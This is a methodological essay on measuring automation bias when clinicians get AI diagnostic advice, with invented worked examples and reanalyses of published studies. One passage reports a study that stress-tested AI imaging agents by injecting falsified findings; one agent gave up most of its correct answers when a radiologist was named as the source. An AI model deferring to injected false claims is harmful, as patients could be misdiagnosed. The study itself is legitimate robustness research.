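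In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, this method gives similar results for two kinds of error, although one rose about twice as much in percentage points. Wrong support raised the rate of missed unsafe medicines by 28.7 points and the rate of withheld safe medicines by 56.9 points. Without support, the students would have caught 50.9% of the unsafe medicines and correctly prescribed 92.6% of the safe ones. They therefore lost about 56% of their right answers on unsafe medicines and 61% on safe ones.

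### Ratios for automation bias and algorithm aversion

Cabitza and colleagues proposed a framework in 2023 for measuring "technology dominance", meaning how far people change their minds after seeing a system's advice and whether the changes help. Campagner and colleagues, who include Cabitza, develop it further. Their automation bias ratio compares the odds of two events:

Automation bias ratio = [a / (N − a)] ÷ [b / (N − b)]

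Here *a* is the number of harmful switches, *b* is the number of right answers that clinicians kept despite wrong advice, and *N* is the total number of decisions. The invented data give (92/908) ÷ (308/692), or 0.23. The similarity to the harmful switch rate of 23% is a coincidence.

The ratio for algorithm aversion, which they call self-anchoring bias, has the same form. It divides the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice by the odds of a helpful switch, which gives (40/960) ÷ (60/940), or 0.65.

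Campagner and colleagues take a value well above 1 as evidence of bias and a value near or below 1 as no significant indication of it. This threshold is hard to defend. The automation bias ratio passes 1 when *a* becomes larger than *b*, which means that clinicians give up more than half of the right answers that the AI contradicts. Clinicians who gave up 45 in every 100 would have a ratio below 1. (The paper states that the ratio equals 1 only when clinicians keep none of their right answers, but under its own formula that happens when they keep half.)

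The threshold affects how Campagner and colleagues interpret a large endoscopy study, in which 274 specialists and trainees assessed short videos of the bowel before and after seeing markings from a simulated AI that was 80% accurate. The automation bias ratio was 0.21, and Campagner and colleagues found no significant evidence of automation bias. Yet that ratio implies that participants abandoned just under a fifth of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

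The ratio also depends on how many other decisions are in the dataset, even if clinicians respond to wrong advice in the same way. If a researcher kept only the 400 invented decisions in which the clinician's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the ratio would fall from 0.23 to 0.09. Adding a very large number of easy cases on which everyone agreed would raise it towards 0.30.

The extra decisions contain no information about what clinicians do when wrong advice contradicts a right answer, although Campagner and colleagues argue that using all the decisions makes the estimate more precise. Dividing 92 by 308 leaves out the extra decisions and gives odds of 0.30. The harmful switch rate is even easier to understand.

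### Measures of influence

Of these measures, Campagner and colleagues' Influence Index has the name closest to "automation bias index", but it measures how much clinicians' agreement with the AI changes between their first and final answers, rather than automation bias. It corrects both levels of agreement for chance, because two people guessing between two diagnoses will often agree, and then subtracts the first from the final.

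Suppose that both diagnoses in the invented data are equally common and that clinicians and the AI choose each equally often. Chance agreement is then 50%. First answers also agree with the AI 50% of the time, so their corrected agreement is zero. Final answers agree with the AI 65.2% of the time, so their corrected agreement is (65.2 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.30. The Influence Index is therefore 0.30.

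The Influence Index does not measure whether the advice improved accuracy. If 92 of the switches had been helpful and 60 harmful, accuracy would have risen to 83.2% and the index would still be 0.30.

The paper's measure of "appropriate reliance" takes correctness into account. It counts helpful switches and right answers kept against wrong advice, which together make up 368 of the invented decisions. When the clinician and the AI agree from the start, it counts the decision only if the clinician's confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. The same final answers could therefore score from 37% to 87%, depending on how confidence changed.

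This creates a problem when clinicians are already confident. In one study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 12 radiologists read 120 knee scans with a simulated AI and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A radiologist who starts at 6 cannot become more confident, so her correct agreement with the AI is not counted.

The group scored 0.28 for appropriate reliance. The paper's "appropriate influence" measure compares this score with the score expected by chance, and its value of −0.59 implies a chance score of about 0.55. Radiologists with low initial confidence scored 0.50 when they received advice without an explanation. Campagner and colleagues suggest that unsure radiologists may be more willing to accept the AI's value, but these radiologists also had more room to gain confidence.

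The same study produced a self-anchoring ratio of 6.94, the highest of the four studies in the paper. Campagner and colleagues recommend making radiologists more aware of the technology's potential. But the radiologists were 79% accurate alone, and the AI was 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 52% of their disagreements, so the radiologists lost little by usually keeping their own answers.

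### Signal detection

A low harmful switch rate can mean that clinicians recognise wrong advice or that they rarely accept any advice. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these explanations by treating correct advice as the signal that a clinician has to distinguish from wrong advice.

The calculation uses only the decisions in which the first answer and the advice disagree. Clinicians in the invented example accept 60% of the right advice in these cases and 23% of the wrong advice. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% is zero:

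d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.23) = 0.25 + 0.74 = 0.99

c = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.23)] = −½ × (0.25 − 0.74) = 0.24

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well clinicians tell right advice from wrong. It is zero if they accept both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures their general readiness to accept advice. It is positive if they lean towards their own answers and negative if they lean towards the AI's.

Suppose another group also accepts 23% of wrong advice, but only 23% of right advice. Its harmful switch rate is the same, but its *d′* is zero. Training this group to be more suspicious would not help, because its members already reject most advice and cannot tell which advice is wrong.

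With all 1,000 decisions included, clinicians' final answers match 92% of right advice and 38.4% of wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of 1.70 and a *c* of −0.56. The clinicians now appear to lean towards the AI because the calculation includes cases in which they agreed with it before seeing its advice.

The usual signal detection formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and they don't work when a clinician accepts all or none of the advice. Researchers can adjust the counts slightly to handle these cases, but one clinician's *d′* is still unreliable if she saw only a few planted errors.

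### The same clinicians with a better AI

Suppose the clinicians in the invented example switch at the same rates as before, but the AI is now right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, 900 come with right advice and 100 with wrong advice. First answers are still right 80% of the time in each group. On average, the clinicians lose 18.4 right answers when the advice is wrong (23% of 80) and gain 108 when it is right (60% of 180), so their accuracy rises from 80% to 89.0%.

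The table includes two more measures from Campagner and colleagues. "Dominance orientation" is the number of switches to a right answer minus the number of switches to a wrong one, divided by the total number of switches. "AI decision impact" is the odds of a right final answer divided by the odds of a right first answer, so a value above 1 means the clinicians improved.

| Measure (invented data) | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
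|---|---|---|
| Harmful switch rate | 23% | 23% |
| Helpful switch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Harmful switches among all decisions | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Influence Index | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Dominance orientation | −0.21 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Criterion, c | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AI decision impact | 0.83 | 2.01 |
| Accuracy after advice | 76.8% | 89.0% |

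The clinicians behave as before, so a measure of their behaviour should stay the same. Only the two switch rates and the two signal detection measures do. The automation bias ratio gets slightly worse, even though the AI now helps the clinicians.

An automation bias index therefore measures susceptibility to wrong advice, not net harm. The net effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often clinicians accept its correct advice when they would otherwise be wrong. With the switch rates in this example, the AI improves clinicians' accuracy if it is right more than about 61% of the time. It can help clinicians even if it is less accurate than they are, because they accept its right advice more readily than its wrong advice.

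The next table shows how the best harmful switch rate depends on the AI's accuracy. The clinicians' *d′* stays at 0.99 while their readiness to accept advice varies.

| Criterion, c (invented data) | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate | Accuracy with 50% AI | Accuracy with 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 18% | 3% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 0.24 | 60% | 23% | 76.8% | 89.0% |
| −0.82 | 91% | 63% | 64.0% | 91.3% |

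For clinicians with this ability to judge advice, accuracy is highest at a criterion of 1.40 with the weaker AI and −0.82 with the stronger one. A clinician who aimed only to reduce the harmful switch rate would choose the top row in both cases, which would lower her accuracy with the 90% AI by more than eight points.

Clinicians may respond differently to a tool once they learn that it is more accurate. Reweighting shows what would happen if their behaviour stayed the same, so researchers should test that assumption before using the result to predict the effect of a new tool.

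An electrocardiogram study that Campagner and colleagues analysed shows the same pattern in real data. Twenty-one medical professionals, whose own first answers were 56% accurate, classified 20 traces with a simulated AI that was 70% accurate. Novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation had the highest automation bias ratio in the study, 0.62, but also gained the most from the AI, with a decision impact of 2.07 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.99).

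### An application to ear infections

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) applied Cabitza's ratios to the diagnosis of middle-ear disease in children. Hedman and colleagues showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden, including general practitioners, doctors training in general practice and medical students. Participants decided whether each eardrum was normal, showed acute infection, or had fluid behind it without acute infection.

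Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. The participants did not know this and received no information about the tool's accuracy.

The automation bias ratio was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years' clinical experience, 1.1 for those with six to 10 years, and 0.9 for those with 11 or more. The equivalent harmful switch rates fall from roughly 58% to 47%. Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but their data contradict this, since those physicians' accuracy on the three images with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%. A ratio of 0.9 means only that they kept slightly more of their right answers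 than they gave up.

The difference between the groups is also uncertain, and Hedman and colleagues give no intervals for the ratios. The 34 members of the most experienced group made 102 decisions with wrong advice, and their first answers were right in about 57 of them. Even if the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 34% to 60% for this group's 47% and about 47% to 69% for the students' 58%. The study is therefore weak evidence that experience protects clinicians. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions cut even very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

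Hedman and colleagues do publish counts for the whole sample, so other researchers can check the results. When wrong advice followed a right first answer, participants changed to a wrong diagnosis 174 times and kept the right one 148 times, a harmful switch rate of 54%. Because there were three possible diagnoses, some of the 174 changes may have been to a wrong diagnosis that the AI had not favoured.

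The advice may not have caused all of these switches. Participants who were wrong at first and then saw wrong advice still switched to the right diagnosis in 44 of 455 cases, which suggests that some people simply gave different answers the second time. The three images with wrong advice were also harder. Without advice, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the other images, and people probably abandon an answer more easily when they are unsure of it.

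The helpful switch rate is less certain. The counts give 784 helpful switches out of 1,530 opportunities, or 51%. But by the same counts, participants were right 78% of the time after right advice, while the paper's accuracy results give 83%. Depending on which counts are wrong, the helpful switch rate could be as high as about 67%. The discrepancy does not affect the 54%, which comes from the counts for wrong advice, because those match the accuracy results.

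A harmful switch rate of 54% and a helpful switch rate between 51% and 67% give a *d′* between about −0.1 and 0.3. Participants were therefore poor at telling whether advice that contradicted them was right, though the harder images may explain some of this. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the advice was right for 18 of the 21 images.

### When the answer is a percentage

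In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. The 25% threshold is the level needed for direct DNA sequencing.

The threshold matters for treatment, but counting only switches across it misses much of the AI's influence. Suppose the true value is 30%. An expert who moves from 26% to 24% after seeing the AI's estimate has made a harmful switch because she crossed the threshold, while an expert who moves from 30% to 70% has not, although her estimate is now much worse.

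The size of the errors recovers some of this information. There were 19 harmful switches with a 10-second time limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off from the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

Anchoring can be measured on the percentages themselves. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

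If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and then revises hers to 55%, she has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she moves past it. It is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

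Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the index that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The average was 0.51, which they interpreted as moderate anchoring.

This version also counts changes unrelated to the advice. If the pathologist moves from 40% down to 35%, away from the AI's 70%, she scores 5/(5 + 35), or 0.125, as if she had moved slightly towards it. If the AI's estimate matches her initial 40% and she later writes 45%, she scores 0.5. Ordinary inconsistency between her two estimates therefore pushes the average above zero.

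Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's estimate. The weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. This method preserves the direction of a change, but it does not show that the AI caused it. The expert's second look and the AI's estimate both reflect the actual number of tumour cells in the image, so an accurate AI would help to predict the final estimate even if the expert never saw its output. A control group without AI would show how much of the 0.44 comes from this overlap.

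The cases where the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's own provide better evidence of anchoring. The AI's influence was weaker in those cases but still statistically significant. The overlap explanation fits this less well, since a fresh look at the image should not usually bring an expert closer to a worse estimate.

Even if the AI's influence accounted for the entire weight of 0.44, that weight would not necessarily be excessive. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice, whereas people typically move about 30% of the way. The right weight depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI each are, as does the right harmful switch rate.

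### What to report with the index

An automation bias index is hard to interpret on its own. A paper should report it with:

- The counts and the denominator. Counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer and find mistakes. In the knee scan study, the published automation bias ratio for all radiologists is 0.02, but the four groups by specialism and type of advice have ratios from 0.06 to 0.22. If those groups make up the whole sample, the overall figure can't be right, but without the counts readers can't correct it.
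- The AI's error rate, both in the test and in the setting where clinicians will use it. Readers need both to estimate the net effect on accuracy.
- The helpful switch rate, which readers also need to calculate the net effect and *d′*.
- A confidence interval. For 92 harmful switches out of 400, a simple 95% interval runs from about 19% to 27%, and the true uncertainty is greater because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

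Published intervals also need checking, because they can be too narrow. In one study by Campagner and colleagues, seven orthopaedists each read 12 X-rays, making 84 decisions in total. The paper reports that the better performers agreed with the AI 75% of the time, with a 95% interval of 74% to 76%. Even if all 84 decisions came from that group and were independent, the interval would run from about 66% to 84%.

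## Comparing AI advice with a human colleague's advice

Wrong advice from a colleague can also lead a clinician to give up a right answer, so a harmful switch rate measured only with AI advice doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. Suppose that rate is 23%. If the same clinicians would switch only 5% of the time after the same wrong advice from a colleague, most of the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. If they would switch just as often for a colleague, training them to distrust machines would be the wrong remedy.

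A source comparison can distinguish these. It also cancels out the switches clinicians would have made on a second look anyway, since those should be about equally common under either label.

### The objection to Qazi's trial

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the 14-point gap in Qazi's trial resembles the known effect of inaccurate information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also reason her way towards it, but that would not be automation bias. Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether the same errors would have had a smaller effect if they had been attributed to a doctor.

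An experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives the objection some support. Physicians decided how much of a drug to give to patients whom an AI had classified, sometimes wrongly, as highly sensitive to treatment. Most gave more doses to the wrongly classified patients and then judged the drug more effective for them. The researchers expected a stronger effect among physicians who thought the AI reliable or had a positive attitude to AI, but they detected no such difference. If faith in machines caused the effect, these views probably should have made a difference, though a short questionnaire may measure them badly.

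According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they see the system as superior to their own judgement. Both explanations can also apply to advice from colleagues. A clinician can overlook an error in a colleague's note, and she may think a senior specialist's judgement is better than hers. The second explanation is specific to machines only if she rates the machine above the people she would otherwise ask, and it is worth testing whether clinicians do.

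AI advice can do more harm than a colleague's advice even if clinicians defer to both equally. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a 2021 comparison of advice sources, notes that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss it with them. AI software can show a diagnosis for every patient before the physician has reviewed the case.

In an invented example, a clinician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI and her colleague are each wrong 10% of the time, and her harmful switch rate is 15% for both. If the AI advises her on 1,000 cases, it will be wrong in 100 of them. She would have been right in about 80 of those, so she loses about 12 right answers. If she asks the colleague about only 50 cases, she loses fewer than one. (She also gains fewer right answers from the colleague, and in practice she would ask about the harder cases.)

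This reply explains why wrong AI advice matters, but it doesn't answer the objection. To test whether Qazi's physicians deferred because the advice came from a machine, researchers could add two groups who are told that an experienced physician wrote the same recommendations. One group would receive the version with the planted errors, and the other would receive the version without them.

### Changing only the label

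To isolate the effect of the advice's source, researchers write each piece of advice once and randomly assign clinicians to see it labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. They keep the wording, stated confidence, planted error, timing and delivery the same under both labels, then compare the harmful switch rates.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes a very simple version of this comparison. Forty-six members of the public, recruited from an online panel, looked at X-rays with a cue above them that read either "Radiologists: Fractured" or "AI: Fractured" (or "Not Fractured"). The advice was right on 60% of trials. The experiment can't show how clinicians behave, but researchers could easily reuse the format with them.

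The test should include correct advice under both labels, because harmful switch rates alone can make the AI label look purely damaging. Suppose the harmful switch rate is 23% for AI and 15% for a colleague, while the helpful switch rate is 60% for AI and 45% for the colleague. Sensitivity is then almost the same for both (a *d′* of 0.99 and 0.91), but the criterion is 0.24 for AI and 0.58 for the colleague. These clinicians are more willing to accept advice labelled as AI, whether it is right or wrong, but they are no worse at telling the difference.

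Researchers can easily misjudge how expert the colleague in the comparison should be. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians disagreed about whether a second opinion from AI was like one from a colleague with more, equal or less expertise. If the advice is labelled only "AI" or "a colleague", each participant will decide for herself how expert each source is. A researcher who compares an AI with a junior doctor may find only that clinicians listen more to whichever seems more competent.

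Telling clinicians that the AI and the colleague are equally accurate keeps assumptions about accuracy from affecting the comparison. But clinicians may defer more to AI on the ward because they believe it is more accurate, and this design would hide that. It tests whether clinicians defer to a machine more than its accuracy justifies, while a study that doesn't state equal accuracy measures the combined effect of the label and clinicians' existing beliefs about each source. Both are useful, but a paper should make clear which one it tested.

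The format of advice can matter more than how its source is labelled. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which some physicians received an LLM's standard answer and others received a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses. When both the leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, physicians followed the diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list and 30.6% with the standard answer. When only the diagnosis was wrong, the figures were 63.3% and 25.0%. The LLM may have made its mistakes on different cases in the two formats, so format may not explain the whole gap. But if a study presented the AI's advice as a list and the colleague's as a short paragraph, a difference of this size could easily hide any effect of the source. The two sets of advice therefore need to match in format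 and length.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) shows how the way advice is delivered can confound a comparison between sources. The study tested AI agents, not clinicians. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding, either as data from an image-analysis tool or as a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers after the radiologist's sentence, but only 1 of 13 after the tool's output.

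As Roy and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the label made the difference. The agent always received the radiologist's claim, which was in prose, but it received the tool's claim only if it called the tool, and then as data. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent didn't call the tool in seven of 15 cases, so it never received the false finding, but the researchers counted these cases as correct answers. Excluding them raises the error rate from 20.0% to 37.5%. The researchers suggest adding one condition in which the machine's claim arrives as prose and another in which the radiologist's claim arrives through the tool. A study of clinicians would have the same problem if participants saw the colleague's advice automatically but had to click to see the AI's.

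Participants also have to believe the label. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material without knowing whether a junior colleague or an AI had selected it. They identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases, got it wrong in 24.9% and were unsure in the rest. The study hid the source and varied the content, whereas a source comparison keeps the content the same and changes the label. Still, the result suggests that researchers could swap the labels on such material without making participants suspicious. Clinicians may recognise a long LLM answer more easily, so a study that uses one should ask participants afterwards who they think wrote it.

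Even a perfectly controlled design isolates only the effect of the label, which is just part of the difference between consulting an AI and consulting a person. Unlike fixed text, a colleague can say "I'm not sure about this one" or answer a question.

### How many clinicians a comparison needs

In another invented example, 20 clinicians receive advice labelled as AI and 20 others receive the same advice labelled as a colleague's. Each clinician makes 20 relevant decisions, meaning decisions in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. (If first answers are right 80% of the time and half the advice is wrong, each clinician needs about 50 cases.) The harmful switch rate is 23% (92 out of 400) for advice labelled as AI and 15% (60 out of 400) for advice labelled as a colleague's, a difference of 8 percentage points.

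The simple 95% interval comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/400)

This gives a range of 2.6 to 13.4 points, which overstates the evidence that clinicians defer more to AI. The formula treats the 400 decisions in each group as if each came from a different clinician. Some clinicians switch readily and others hardly ever do, so 20 decisions by one person are less informative than 20 decisions by 20 people.

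The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician either always switches or never does. The design effect uses it to calculate how much the variance increases:

Design effect = 1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 400 decisions in each group therefore give about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the interval widens by a factor of √2.9, or 1.7, to about −1.2 to 17.2 points. The data are compatible with both no difference and a difference twice as large as the one observed.

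The next table shows what happens if the researchers double the number of decisions and observe the same two rates.

| Clinicians per group (invented) | Decisions per clinician | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2.6 to 13.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 0.1 | −1.2 to 17.2 points |
| 20 | 40 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 16.5 points |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.5 to 14.5 points |

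Recruiting more clinicians narrows the interval much more than giving the same clinicians more cases. Even with unlimited cases, 20 clinicians per group would give an interval of about 0.4 to 15.6 points. A study with 20 relevant decisions per clinician would need about 55 clinicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

A study that shows each clinician both labels would need fewer participants, since each clinician would serve as their own comparison. But clinicians may notice what the study is testing and try to treat both sources fairly. Researchers could present the labels in separate blocks, randomize the order of the blocks, and check whether the first block alone gives a similar result.

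An interval that includes zero does not show that clinicians defer equally to AI and to colleagues. To support that claim, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The intervals in the table are all much too wide for that.

### Gaube's chest X-ray experiment

The best-known comparison of how clinicians respond to AI and human advice predates the widespread use of LLMs. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from US and Canadian hospitals. Each participant diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest X-ray, a short clinical history and diagnostic advice for each.

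Human experts produced all of the advice, but some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions included a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each physician saw only one label, because the researchers worried that seeing both would lead people to adjust their ratings deliberately. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, and a computer chose which two for each physician. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible findings, and six additional radiologists helped check that the advice was believable.

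Physicians rated the advice on scales from 1 to 7 for agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other physicians also rated it lower, but the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The label had no statistically significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, but radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians about 38 points less. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, 28% accepted both and the rest accepted one, so they accepted wrong advice about half the time. The same calculation gives about 62% for the other physicians.

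These percentages aren't harmful switch rates, because nobody recorded the physicians' first answers and no group worked without advice. These omissions don't make the comparison between labels unfair, but they probably make any difference look smaller, since physicians who would have been wrong under either label don't contribute to it.

The scoring also credited physicians with a right answer when they rejected a wrong diagnosis, even if the alternative they gave was wrong too. "Accuracy" with wrong advice is therefore the share of wrong advice that physicians rejected. This share is arguably more useful than true diagnostic accuracy for comparing sources of advice, but it overstates how many patients would have received the right diagnosis.

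The experiment was too small to establish that physicians defer equally to AI and to people, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that. With two wrong-advice cases each, the radiologists made about 138 relevant decisions per label. If they had accepted exactly half the wrong advice under both labels, a simple 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an 8-point difference like the one in the invented example. The result does make a very large effect of the label unlikely.

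The radiologists rated AI-labelled advice as worse but showed no clear sign of following it less. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real attitudes. Either way, a survey in which clinicians say they distrust AI is poor evidence that wrong AI advice won't mislead them.

### Comparisons since 2021

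A follow-up study gives slight evidence of more deference to AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used a similar task but gave only correct advice, some of it with markings on the X-ray. They analysed data from 222 physicians and six cases. For advice without markings, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high when the advice was labelled as coming from AI as when it was labelled as coming from a human (odds ratio 2.10, 95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). For advice with markings, the paper's figures imply an odds ratio of only about 1.2.

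Averaged over both kinds of advice, the AI label raised accuracy by about three points among radiologists and four among other physicians, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the difference in the detailed results is only 0.03 points on a 7-point scale. Since all the advice was correct, the experiment can only suggest that physicians accept correct advice a little more readily from AI. It did not test whether they also accept more wrong advice from AI.

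The 2023 data provide a rough check on the invented intraclass correlation of 0.1. Differences between physicians account for about 12% of the variation that the paper's model leaves unexplained. This figure is on the model's log-odds scale and comes from responses to correct advice.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 clinician studies published up to May 2025 and found little other direct evidence. They cite three studies that compared clinicians' acceptance of AI and human advice: the two by Gaube's group and one by Cabitza from 2019. They report that in the Cabitza study and the 2023 X-ray study, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when told that it came from a human. The published results of the 2023 study don't support this, because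 all the advice was correct and physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI. Cabitza's study is therefore the review's only evidence that clinicians defer less to AI than to humans. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, so it may have missed some small comparisons.

No study from 2024 to 2026, including studies of LLM advice, appears to have given clinicians the same wrong advice under both an AI label and a human colleague label. Qazi's trial and *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* each compare one kind of AI advice with another. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) notes that most evidence of over-trust and aversion comes from outside medicine or studies with a single source of advice.

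Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people may adopt algorithmic advice more readily than human advice, because the pathology experts in their study moved further towards the AI's estimates than people in other studies usually moved towards another person's. The comparison is weak because the earlier studies used different people and tasks, and because the experts' ordinary inconsistency inflated the version of the index that Rosbach and colleagues used.

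Results from outside the medical profession are mixed too. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 students assessed job applicants. Those given advice labelled as human got 70.4% right, compared with 67.4% for those given advice labelled as AI. In a second experiment, the human-label group got 67.0% right and the AI-label group 68.1%. In both experiments, wrong advice led to accuracy about 15 points lower than right advice did. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people who were not clinicians rated medical advice as slightly less reliable when it was labelled as AI. However, the 2021 experiment shows why ratings of advice can't replace measurements of the decisions people make with it.

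But Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. If this held for diagnostic advice, wrong advice from AI should mislead experts less than the same advice from a colleague. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment showed the aversion in their ratings but not clearly in their diagnoses, so a count that combines studies of attitudes with studies of decisions could exaggerate the effect on patients.

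### Whether clinicians defer more to AI

The evidence does not show that clinicians defer more to AI than to colleagues. Only one of these experiments is known to have given clinicians the same wrong advice labelled as coming from AI and from a colleague. It found no clear difference in deference, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one in either direction. The 2023 experiment weakly suggests more deference to AI, but only when the advice is right, and Cabitza's study suggests more deference to colleagues.

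The claim about experienced clinicians in particular has even less support. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment were experts at the task, but they averaged only about seven years of experience, and most were under 35. The mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes included very experienced radiologists, but all its suggestions were labeled as coming from AI, so we can't tell how those radiologists would have responded to the same suggestions from a colleague.

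The claim could still be true. A senior consultant may defer very little to AI but even less to her colleagues, few of whom outrank her, while a junior doctor may defer a great deal to both. To test this, researchers would have to compare the effect of the label between senior and junior clinicians, not just measure how often senior clinicians follow AI. That takes about four times as many participants. Under the same assumptions as in the invented comparison, a study would need about 440 clinicians, half senior and half junior, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the two effects.

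## Testing whether experience protects

Experience could make wrong AI advice more or less dangerous. A clinician who knows the work well may recognise an error that a beginner would accept, but one who has seen a tool succeed for years may have stopped looking for errors. Results reported "by experience" can hide this difference, because "experience" can mean clinical seniority, skill at the particular task or time spent with the tool.

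Years in practice, skill at the task and familiarity with the AI tool don't always go together. A cardiologist with 25 years in practice may be a beginner at reading brain scans, and a trainee may use the hospital's new software every day while her consultant has never opened it. Job titles don't capture these differences, so researchers should record each clinician's years in practice, measure her skill on some cases without AI advice, and ask how much she has used the tool. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* takes a similar approach with 136 radiologists, treating years of experience, a subspecialty in chest radiology and experience with AI tools as separate predictors of how much AI helps.

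The study also groups the radiologists by how much AI actually changed their performance. The gap between these groups is a benchmark for judging any predictor. If the gap between senior and junior radiologists is only a small fraction of that benchmark, seniority explains little of why AI helps some radiologists more than others.

### Switch rates and numbers of errors

Suppose novices and experts each see 100 cases with wrong advice, and nobody who starts with a wrong answer ends with a right one.

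| Invented example | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 50 | 85 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 20 | 21 |
| Harmful switch rate | 40% | 25% |
| Right final answers | 30 | 64 |

The experts are less likely than the novices to switch from a right answer to a wrong one on bad advice. But wrong advice causes almost the same number of errors in each group, because the experts start with more right answers. If the experts had switched at the novices' rate, they would have made 34 of these errors instead of 21.

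A paper should report both figures. The harmful switch rate measures how easily a clinician gives up a right answer, which matters for training. The number of induced errors per 100 cases measures how many patients the wrong advice harms, which matters to a hospital deciding which clinicians need safeguards. A hospital that saw only the rate might exempt its experts and miss half of the induced errors, but it might conclude that expertise makes no difference if it saw only the number.

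Comparing only the final answers is even more misleading. The experts were 35 points ahead of the novices before anyone saw the advice, so their final 34-point lead only looks like strong protection.

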